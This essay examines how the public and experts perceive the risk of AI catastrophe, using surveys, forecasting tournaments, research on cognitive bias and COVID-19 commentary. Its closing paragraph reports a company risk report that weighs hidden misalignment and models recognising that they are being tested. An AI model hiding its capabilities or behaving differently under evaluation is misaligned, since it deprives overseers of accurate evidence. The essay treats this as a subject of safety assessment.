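In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its competitor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

This looks like social amplification. Kasperson and colleagues thought a resignation for reasons of conscience was one of the events that might alarm people.

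However, more attention does not have to mean more fear. The September polls came out while people were discussing the subject, but they can show a change only where someone had asked the same question before. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life had hardly changed since March, while YouGov reported in a headline that concerns were "rising quickly". Both may be right, because a warning about extinction could make the risks of AI seem more serious without changing what anyone expects from a chatbot at work. Chapman collected its data in the spring, so the top-ten ranking cannot be a result of the resignation.

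The best evidence of amplification would come from a panel of people who had answered a question about human survival shortly before the resignation and answered it again afterwards. Separate polls are less precise, because with two samples the size of Chapman's, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance. Researchers would also need to compare people who had heard about Coxon with people who hadn't, and to take account of each person's earlier answers, since people who were already worried are more likely to follow the news. Daily counts of news stories would show whether concern rose before or after the coverage. Other events at the time, including warnings about rogue AI agents and local disputes over data centres, could each have produced the same rise.

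A further survey some months later would show whether the concern lasted. Sales of flood insurance suggest that it might fade if nothing happened.

Even a clear rise in concern after the resignation would not show that people had overreacted, because a resignation can be evidence of danger. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI companies were concealing a serious danger, and that a resignation like this was twice as likely if they were. That person should raise the estimate to about 18%. But a large company has many employees, and one of them will probably leave with a public warning eventually, whether or not anything is wrong. If so, the resignation is weaker evidence and the estimate should rise by less. Someone who raised it to 90% would almost certainly have gone too far, but polls of "concern" would not detect the mistake.

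### What do worried people do?

Many people who worry about AI still use it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 65% had used a language model in the past week. At least 29% must have done both. The real figure is probably higher, though the question may have exaggerated their pessimism, since they had to choose between that statement and an optimistic one. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. If both surveys describe the same population, at least 38% of Americans had that concern and had used a language model in the past week.

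Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also found that concern was high but many people used AI regularly, including for questions about their health and household budgets.

People who tell pollsters they fear an AI catastrophe may mean it even if they keep using chatbots. Refusing to use one would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and the person who refused would lose the benefit. Someone who is sincerely afraid of climate change may still drive to work for the same reason. Continued use would be better evidence against fears about using AI itself, such as becoming too dependent on it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of the people who used language models said they were becoming too dependent on them.

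Someone who fears a danger they cannot reduce alone might support rules that bind everyone, and Americans say they want such rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

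These answers don't show how much people would give up for safety. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and slower development may not seem like a sacrifice to people who already think AI is moving too fast. Quinnipiac's respondents also had a reason other than dread to want outside checks, since 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. A harder test would be to ask people to accept a higher tax or a less capable assistant in return for a stated reduction in risk, or to look at whether they change their vote. Navigator Research found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it, so even voters who cared mainly about AI might not know whom to choose.

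## Are probability estimates of AI catastrophe distorted?

Polls of concern can't show whether people overestimate the danger from AI, because "very concerned" is not a probability. Some researchers ask for a probability instead. Since nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, these researchers can't compare the answers with the correct figure, as Lichtenstein and colleagues did with estimates of tornado deaths. They can still test whether the answers change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the layout of a questionnaire, and check how well the same people have forecast other things.

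### The newest numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The worst event it covers is AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

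Each figure assumes one kind of future, so a headline that gave the 10% without its condition would overstate the experts' estimate. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100, and thought the two futures were equally likely and the only ones possible, would put the chance at 6%.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave this a 35% chance, lower than the median expert (62%) or the median superforecaster (70%).

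People who work on existential risk give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on the subject estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question was not limited to AI, and one respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

The most quoted estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In September he backed Jacob Coxon's warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The institute's experts gave at most half that probability to a lesser catastrophe by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*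 reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%.

The people who gave these estimates weren't chosen to represent any larger group, and they aren't all estimating the same event. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some insiders use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it more broadly.

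The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much.

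Many of the figures still in circulation come from two older studies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The institute's 2023 summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%.

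| Who answered | When | Outcome | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | the same, rapid progress | 10% |
| Existential-risk specialists | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | March 2026 | extinction or near-extinction from AI, by 2100 | about 3% (mean) |
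| AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | extinction from AI, by 2100 | 0.38% |

The Metaculus figure comes from an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a person could favour either policy whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

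### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The way researchers ask for a probability can greatly change the answer. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of other probabilities, most of them tiny, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn would become US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

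The first estimate fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. The two sets of answers can't both be close to the truth, so this is strong evidence that something distorts laypeople's estimates of extinction risk.

The low answers may be distorted too. People who have just read the odds for lightning and presidents may start from those odds and adjust too little, just as people who see a scale from 0 to 100 may choose 5 because it looks small. The low answers are also hard to believe. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78 years. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but an extinction risk of 1 in 15 million would make them more than 1,000 times safer, even with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases in the world. Most participants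 probably had no settled number in mind.

The organisers changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. A better test would vary them separately, for example by giving some people rare events in percentages and others common events in odds.

The tournament did not repeat this test on its experts and superforecasters. The effect on them is probably much weaker, because many of the experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even a weaker effect could matter, since a drop of only 100-fold would lower the experts' 3% to about 1 in 3,300.

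AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues that the effect is unlikely to explain the 5% in its own survey. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to type a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. The first point addresses rounding but not anchoring, since a researcher without a firm estimate might still settle on 5. The last point is harder to dismiss, although people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to have thought about it.

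Rounding tiny probabilities up to 1% can inflate the median when most people think an event is very unlikely. Suppose 60 people out of 100 believe the chance is 1 in 10,000 but type 1%, and the other 40 believe and type 10%. The median would be 1% instead of 0.01%, while the mean would rise only from 4.0% to 4.6%. The median in AI Impacts' survey was 5%, so raising tiny answers to 1% would not have changed it.

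Survey answers given as ranges can hide small probabilities. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a talk to choose from seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". They counted this answer as 2.5% when calculating averages, even if the person thought extinction was impossible. The next range, 5–20%, was labelled "unlikely", and someone who chose it for the label might not have meant that the chance was as high as 5%.

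Verbal descriptions of risk are even vaguer than numerical estimates. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of people in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning.

### How a story adds probability

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true but can make it sound more likely. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in the early 1980s with a description of Linda, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

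Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

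Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge an event's probability by the evidence its description brings to mind, so the same event can seem more probable when the description lists its parts. Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a random death was from natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure was 32% as a single category and 53% when students judged the parts separately.

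More than 90% of deaths are from natural causes, so splitting the category moved the first estimate closer to the truth and the second further from it. Support theory therefore predicts that listing ways AI could kill everyone will raise people's estimates, but it doesn't predict whether the higher estimates will be less accurate. The students who overlooked missing causes of car trouble had the opposite problem, because their list included too few possibilities.

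The 2023 survey of AI researchers may contain a real case of distortion. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of its extinction question. The first asked about AI advances in general, the second asked about the next 100 years, and the third asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is just one way AI could destroy humanity, so the third version should not have produced a higher answer than the first. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for each of the others.

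Mentioning loss of control may have reminded researchers of a particular story. Chance may also have played a part, since different people answered each version and a small difference between groups can move a median from one round number to the next. But the 2022 survey had the same gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts passed a simple consistency check in 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast for 2100 was 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI, which is lower, as it should be, than their 15% for a catastrophe from any cause.

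### Who answers, and who changes their mind

People who already fear AI are more likely to attend a talk about it, join a tournament about it or make it their career. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied an extreme example, an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

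The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median was 50% before the event and 70% after it. The medians make the change look larger than it was, because people chose from ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

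The audience's initial estimate is more striking than the increase. When AI researchers answered nearly the same question in 2023, their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Progress in AI since then and the assumption that nobody would hold the companies back could explain some of the gap. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, so self-selection probably affected their estimates more than the event did.

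The talk did raise newcomers' estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have been swayed by the speaker's confidence. Some may have given a high number to be polite. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study. And 40 people who answered before the talk did not answer afterwards, so the results may leave out some who were unimpressed.

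Selection could also affect surveys of experts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses AI Impacts' survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded to the survey, so those who shared this concern could have raised the median if they were keener to take part.

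AI Impacts has good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% median. Its invitation said that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. We still don't know what the 85% who did not respond think. Among the groups that AI Impacts could compare, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates, so their lower response rate would have lowered the overall figure slightly.

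About half of the experts dropped out before the tournament ended, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were those most preoccupied with the subject, the dropouts may explain part of the gap between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Reasons an estimate might be too low

Selection can also work in the other direction. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers may underestimate the danger because of the career they chose, or because they have come to see the technical problems as solvable. They offer no data for either explanation.

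The effect of commercial interest is just as hard to determine. A company that sells AI has a reason to play down catastrophe, yet some of the highest public estimates come from people who work for such companies or run them. Hubinger's post appeared a few weeks before Anthropic's planned public share offering, and Axios reports that some people saw it as a disastrous blunder and others as "fear marketing". In AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers, so there is no sign that industry jobs had driven estimates close to zero.

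Unfamiliarity may matter more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The least familiar also tended to be the least worried. These experts may be underestimating the risk because they can't weigh arguments they haven't encountered. But their skepticism may also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject far-fetched are unlikely to read about it.

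Experts could also underestimate the danger because they expect AI to improve more slowly than it does. The institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow.

### What has happened since the tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares these answers with the forecasts from 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four questions about AI.

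| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI.

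If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results of all four questions are worth little more than one result as evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, because they all resulted from the same unexpected leap in language models. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence, but the multiplication is valid only if the results were independent.

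Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

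A forecaster can be wrong about AI progress without being equally wrong about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave a 20% chance that AI far more capable than humans would arrive by 2100, and a 2% chance that such AI would kill everyone if it arrived. The overall estimate would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' actual median. If the surprises in AI progress since then raised the first number to 80%, the overall estimate would rise to 1.6%, about half of what the experts had estimated before those surprises. To go much higher, the superforecaster would have to raise the second number, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

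Most of the disagreement may be about the second number. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much risk other people would see. They suggested that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon find out whether they were right.

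More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The extinction forecasts will probably never get a useful test. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100 and the experts 94%, so survival would barely favour either group's estimate.

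## Can evidence of bias show that a warning is wrong?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the answer to be useful, so people who disagree about AI often argue about each other's psychology. Some say that people fear AI too much because the idea of a rogue AI is so frightening, while others say that people are too calm because they have never lived through such a catastrophe. Both sides have published careful versions of these arguments, drawing on much of the same research.

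### Why people might worry too much

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that superintelligent AI gets more attention than it deserves because it makes such a good story. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that leads people to treat a leader as having exceptional powers, and Agar and Vilaça extend the idea to dangers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered.

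They call new evidence about a danger an "intrinsic" cause of worry and a well-made film an "extrinsic" one, because a film can make people worry more without telling them anything about how likely the danger is. They accept that ChatGPT gave people some reason to worry more about superintelligence, but suspect that fiction caused part of the increase in worry. They also think that people can only worry so much, so fear of Skynet may leave them too little worried about climate change.

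The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that people worry too much. To show that, Agar and Vilaça would need to compare the worry with an estimate of the danger, and they say they offer none. They also accept that an extrinsic cause can bring worry closer to the right level. *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a sudden ice age, was poor science, but it may have led people to take climate change more seriously.

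Fear of an AI catastrophe has probably not crowded out concern about other dangers, either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below climate change, war and unemployment. In its test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Earlier experiments with news headlines found that warnings of AI catastrophe did not reduce concern about AI's present harms.

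Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, gives a reason to discount worry about AI risk without assuming anyone is irrational. People who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones hardest to analyse. Climate researchers have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. People who study rogue AI have had to rely on vague concepts such as "intelligence", rough analogies and observations of systems that may be very different from future ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI a major risk, calls the case for AI risk "the most speculative" in his book on existential risk.

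Suppose several dangers each seem to have a 10% chance of being a major threat. If a danger is easy to study, research will probably show that it is minor, and people will stop worrying about it. If it is hard to study, their estimate will stay at 10%. After a few decades, most of the remaining worries will be about dangers that are hard to study, even if those were never more likely than the others to be major threats.

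It can still be rational to give them priority. Garfinkel imagines two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays and a 90% chance of being the kind that never does. One has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings. If the player learns that the first machine never pays, they should choose the unmarked one, although it probably never pays either.

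The player expects that full information would probably lower the 10% estimate, but this is no reason to lower it now. Full information would have a 90% chance of reducing the estimate to zero and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%, so the average is still 10%. Similarly, someone can expect to look over-worried about AI in hindsight and still be worrying the right amount today.

One reader objected that 10% was too high, because they expected to dismiss about 99% of such ideas after more thought, which would leave a chance of at most about 2%. Garfinkel replied that the 10% applied only to the most plausible candidates, such as overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which worried many serious people but turned out not to be a major risk.

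### Why people might worry too little

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argues that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He cites evidence that people neglect flood insurance and that dams, by making floods rarer, seem to give people a false sense of security. The floods that still happen then do so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

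People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52% (1 − 0.9^7). Extinction could have any of several causes, so people may underestimate the total risk even if they judge each cause correctly. Yudkowsky adds that people seem to think differently when they consider extinction, and that people who would never hurt a child suggest that humanity may not deserve to survive.

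In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, Critch lists psychological biases that may affect the people who build AI. The list comes from a 2018 draft and includes only biases that Critch thought had replicated well. Developers may overestimate their control over a system. They may come to trust it merely because they have worked with it for a long time, since people tend to like what is familiar. They may also persist with a dangerous design because they have invested a lot in it, a mistake software teams seem especially prone to.

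Critch's list also includes optimism bias, people's belief that they are less likely than others to suffer a misfortune. This doesn't apply well to extinction, since an AI that killed everyone would spare nobody. It applies better if each company thinks its own system is safer than its competitors'. Critch conceded that people could also overestimate the risks and so miss out on the benefits of AI, but did not think this was holding back its development.

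*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, explains why the public might dismiss the danger. People tend to assume that life will continue as normal, even in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, survivors in the World Trade Center waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. People also avoid thinking about death and resist ideas that conflict with their beliefs. AI researchers also find it hard to accept that decades of their own work might be very dangerous, a reaction the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has recognised in himself.

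These tendencies could lead people to dismiss a true warning, but PauseAI assumes the warning about AI is true. It suggests that people believe rival explanations, such as the theory that companies are hyping their products, mainly because they are comforting. Some people who reject the warning may be in denial, but others may have studied the arguments and found them weak.

### The same findings on both sides

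Both sides cite the same films. Agar and Vilaça think *Terminator* makes people worry too much, while PauseAI thinks fiction makes them too calm, because the hero usually finds a way to outsmart the machine. Wiggins (2026) suggests in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* that *Terminator 2* may be the most frightening thing that comes to mind about AI, and only for people who have seen it recently. Nuclear power brings to mind bombs and meltdowns, but AI seems like a useful helper, so the affect heuristic would make AI's danger feel small.

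The availability heuristic can also explain errors in either direction. People might underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one, or overestimate it because many can picture Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films.

Vivid detail can also make people either too worried or too calm. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students who were due to visit Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another would pay $7.44 for insurance that covered the whole trip, including that flight. A detailed story of an AI takeover may seem too likely for the same reason, and so may a detailed reassurance. If a technology is safe only when five independent safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the technology has a 59% chance of being safe, even though each added safeguard may make the reassurance more convincing.

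Anyone who knows this research well can therefore explain almost any level of concern as a bias, by attributing alarm to dread and calm to a lack of experience. To know which explanation applies, we would first have to know whether people worry too much or too little, and that depends on how large the danger is.

### What is alarm worth as evidence?

A belief can have a bad cause and still be true. Anxiety may be the only reason a person thinks the stove is on, but the stove may really be on. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

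The cause of other people's alarm still matters if that alarm is our main evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of proposed dangers are real, and that many people become alarmed about 80% of the real ones and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposed dangers, we would expect alarm about 16 of the 20 real ones and 98 of the 980 others. Only 16 of those 114 alarms are justified, so learning that many people are alarmed about a danger raises the probability that it is real from 2% to about 14%.

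Now suppose that people are so easily frightened that alarm arises in 60% of cases without danger. There would be 588 false alarms and still 16 true ones, so alarm would raise the probability only to 2.6%. The table shows these two cases and three others, including what we should think if people stay calm.

| Alarm when the danger is real | Alarm when it is not | Probability if people are alarmed | Probability if people are calm |
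|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 14% | 1.6% |

Evidence of bias can justify a much lower estimate of a danger. Suppose someone started with an estimate of 2% and raised it to 14% because other people were alarmed. If they then learned how easily those people become alarmed, they should lower their estimate to 2.6%, but not below the original 2%. Alarm that would probably have arisen even without a real danger is weak evidence of danger, but still isn't evidence of safety.

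Alarm is evidence against a danger only if people are more likely to be alarmed when the danger is absent than when it is real. This could happen if alarm leads to precautions. People dread plane crashes, so airlines and regulators take great care to prevent them, and flying is safer than driving. The most dreaded hazards might therefore do less harm than others on average. But abandoning the precautions for that reason would bring back the danger.

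The last row of the table represents a society that ignores most dangers, real or not. Alarm in that society is as informative as in the first row, because it is still eight times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. Calm is much less reassuring than in the first row, but it is not evidence of danger. PauseAI's list of reasons for denial can therefore show that public calm is a poor reason to feel safe, but not that AI is dangerous.

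All these results depend on the starting figure. Garfinkel notes that people start from very different figures, and a reader suggested that 50% might be reasonable for a technology more powerful than humans. In the second case in the table, a person who starts at 50% ends at 57%, and a person who starts at 2% ends at 2.6%. Both end close to where they began, so learning that alarm is biased does little to settle their disagreement.

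The starting figure may itself be biased. College graduates gave vastly different estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depending on how researchers asked the question. This is a good reason to distrust such estimates, but it doesn't show which number to use instead.

The example also treats alarm as a signal given without reasons, like a smoke detector that burnt toast can set off. People who warn about AI usually give reasons, and anyone who can judge those reasons has less need to consider how frightened the speaker is.

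### Four columns about COVID-19

Early in 2020, several writers used risk perception research to explain why people feared the new coronavirus. In *The cognitive biases that make coronavirus seem scarier than it is* (Anchorage Daily News, 1 February 2020), David Ropeik, a risk communication consultant, argued that memories of earlier outbreaks, the newness of the virus and the amount of news coverage were all adding to the fear. He called influenza a far greater threat. But he said it was unknown whether the coronavirus outbreak was the great pandemic that experts had predicted, and warned that worrying too little could also be dangerous.

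Later that month, the psychologist David DeSteno wrote in The New York Times that fear of infection was rampant although only 12 people in the United States had confirmed infections. Ritchie (2020), a psychologist who criticised these columns at the end of March, said that DeSteno accepted that quarantine could make sense for a real threat but did not think the facts yet warranted it.

On 28 February, Sunstein wrote for Bloomberg Opinion that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed probability neglect and cited the experiment on electric shocks. He began by conceding that nobody yet knew how large the threat was, but he predicted that unless the disease was soon contained, it would cause much more fear and disruption than the risk warranted.

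In *Why what does not kill us makes us panic*, published on 12 March, Gigerenzer attributed the fear to dread of events that kill many people in a short time. He mainly compared the new virus with the swine flu of 2009, when the British government predicted up to 65,000 deaths but fewer than 500 people died. He also wrote that nobody could calculate the new virus's risks with confidence, and that people would know only in hindsight whether they had overreacted.

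Italy had reported 827 COVID-19 deaths by the day before Gigerenzer's column appeared and more than 10,000 by the end of the month. The disease eventually killed more than a million Americans.

Sunstein changed his conclusion within four weeks. He cited an estimate in his 26 March Bloomberg Opinion column, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*, that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths, a benefit worth more than $8 trillion. Another team estimated the net benefit of stricter measures at about $5 trillion. He warned that a very slow economic recovery could wipe out that gain but concluded, without mentioning his earlier column, that expensive precautions were justified.

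Nothing psychologists learned in those four weeks explains the change, but Sunstein now had estimates of how many people the virus would kill and what it would cost to stop it. Relying on them fit his general view that governments should base decisions on numbers, and his first column would have been better if he had waited for them.

Sunstein may have been right that most Americans and Europeans had little chance of catching the virus in February. The mistake was to use the current number of cases to judge a danger that was growing. If infections double every four days, 12 become about 390,000 in two months. Ritchie points out that people tend to underestimate this kind of growth, a bias that the columnists did not consider. He also suggests that the columnists were biased themselves, but he calls this speculation and quotes Stefan Schubert's advice that "we should mostly look at X itself",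 which here means the virus.

*Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argues that Sunstein was not justified in applying probability neglect to the pandemic. But the death toll does not refute probability neglect itself, because someone who panicked in February 2020 without considering the odds was neglecting probability, even though they were right to be worried.

### Why one pandemic proves little

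COVID-19 is a memorable example because the warning came true. Ritchie told Sutton (2020), in the interview *'We need a certain amount of humility'*, that he wrote his article after reading many pieces that told people they were overestimating the risk. Critics rarely revisit columns that called for calm before an outbreak that faded. Ropeik's list of earlier scares included West Nile virus, SARS, Ebola and Zika, all of which killed far fewer Americans than COVID-19.

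Someone who had dismissed all of those scares, and swine flu and COVID-19 as well, would have been right about the danger to Americans more often than not. But dismissing every scare would still have been a bad rule, because COVID-19 killed far more people than all the others combined. Counting correct calls is a poor way to judge a rule when a single mistake can do so much harm.

Hindsight also makes the columns look worse. Yudkowsky describes an experiment about a city that had not hired a watcher for a drawbridge. The drawbridge then became blocked and caused a flood. Of the people who were told only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood was so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who were also told about the flood, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference.

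To estimate how often alarm is justified, researchers would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, including warnings that people ignored and warnings that led to precautions. COVID-19 would be one entry. It shows that alarm can be right even when psychology can readily explain it, but not how often people are alarmed when there is no danger. Warnings about AI might also be more or less reliable than warnings about a virus that was already killing people.

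### Looking at the AI systems themselves

Direct evidence about AI comes from studying what the systems can do, how they behave and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), partly because the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, Anthropic may underestimate how often models recognise that they are being tested, or the models' abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

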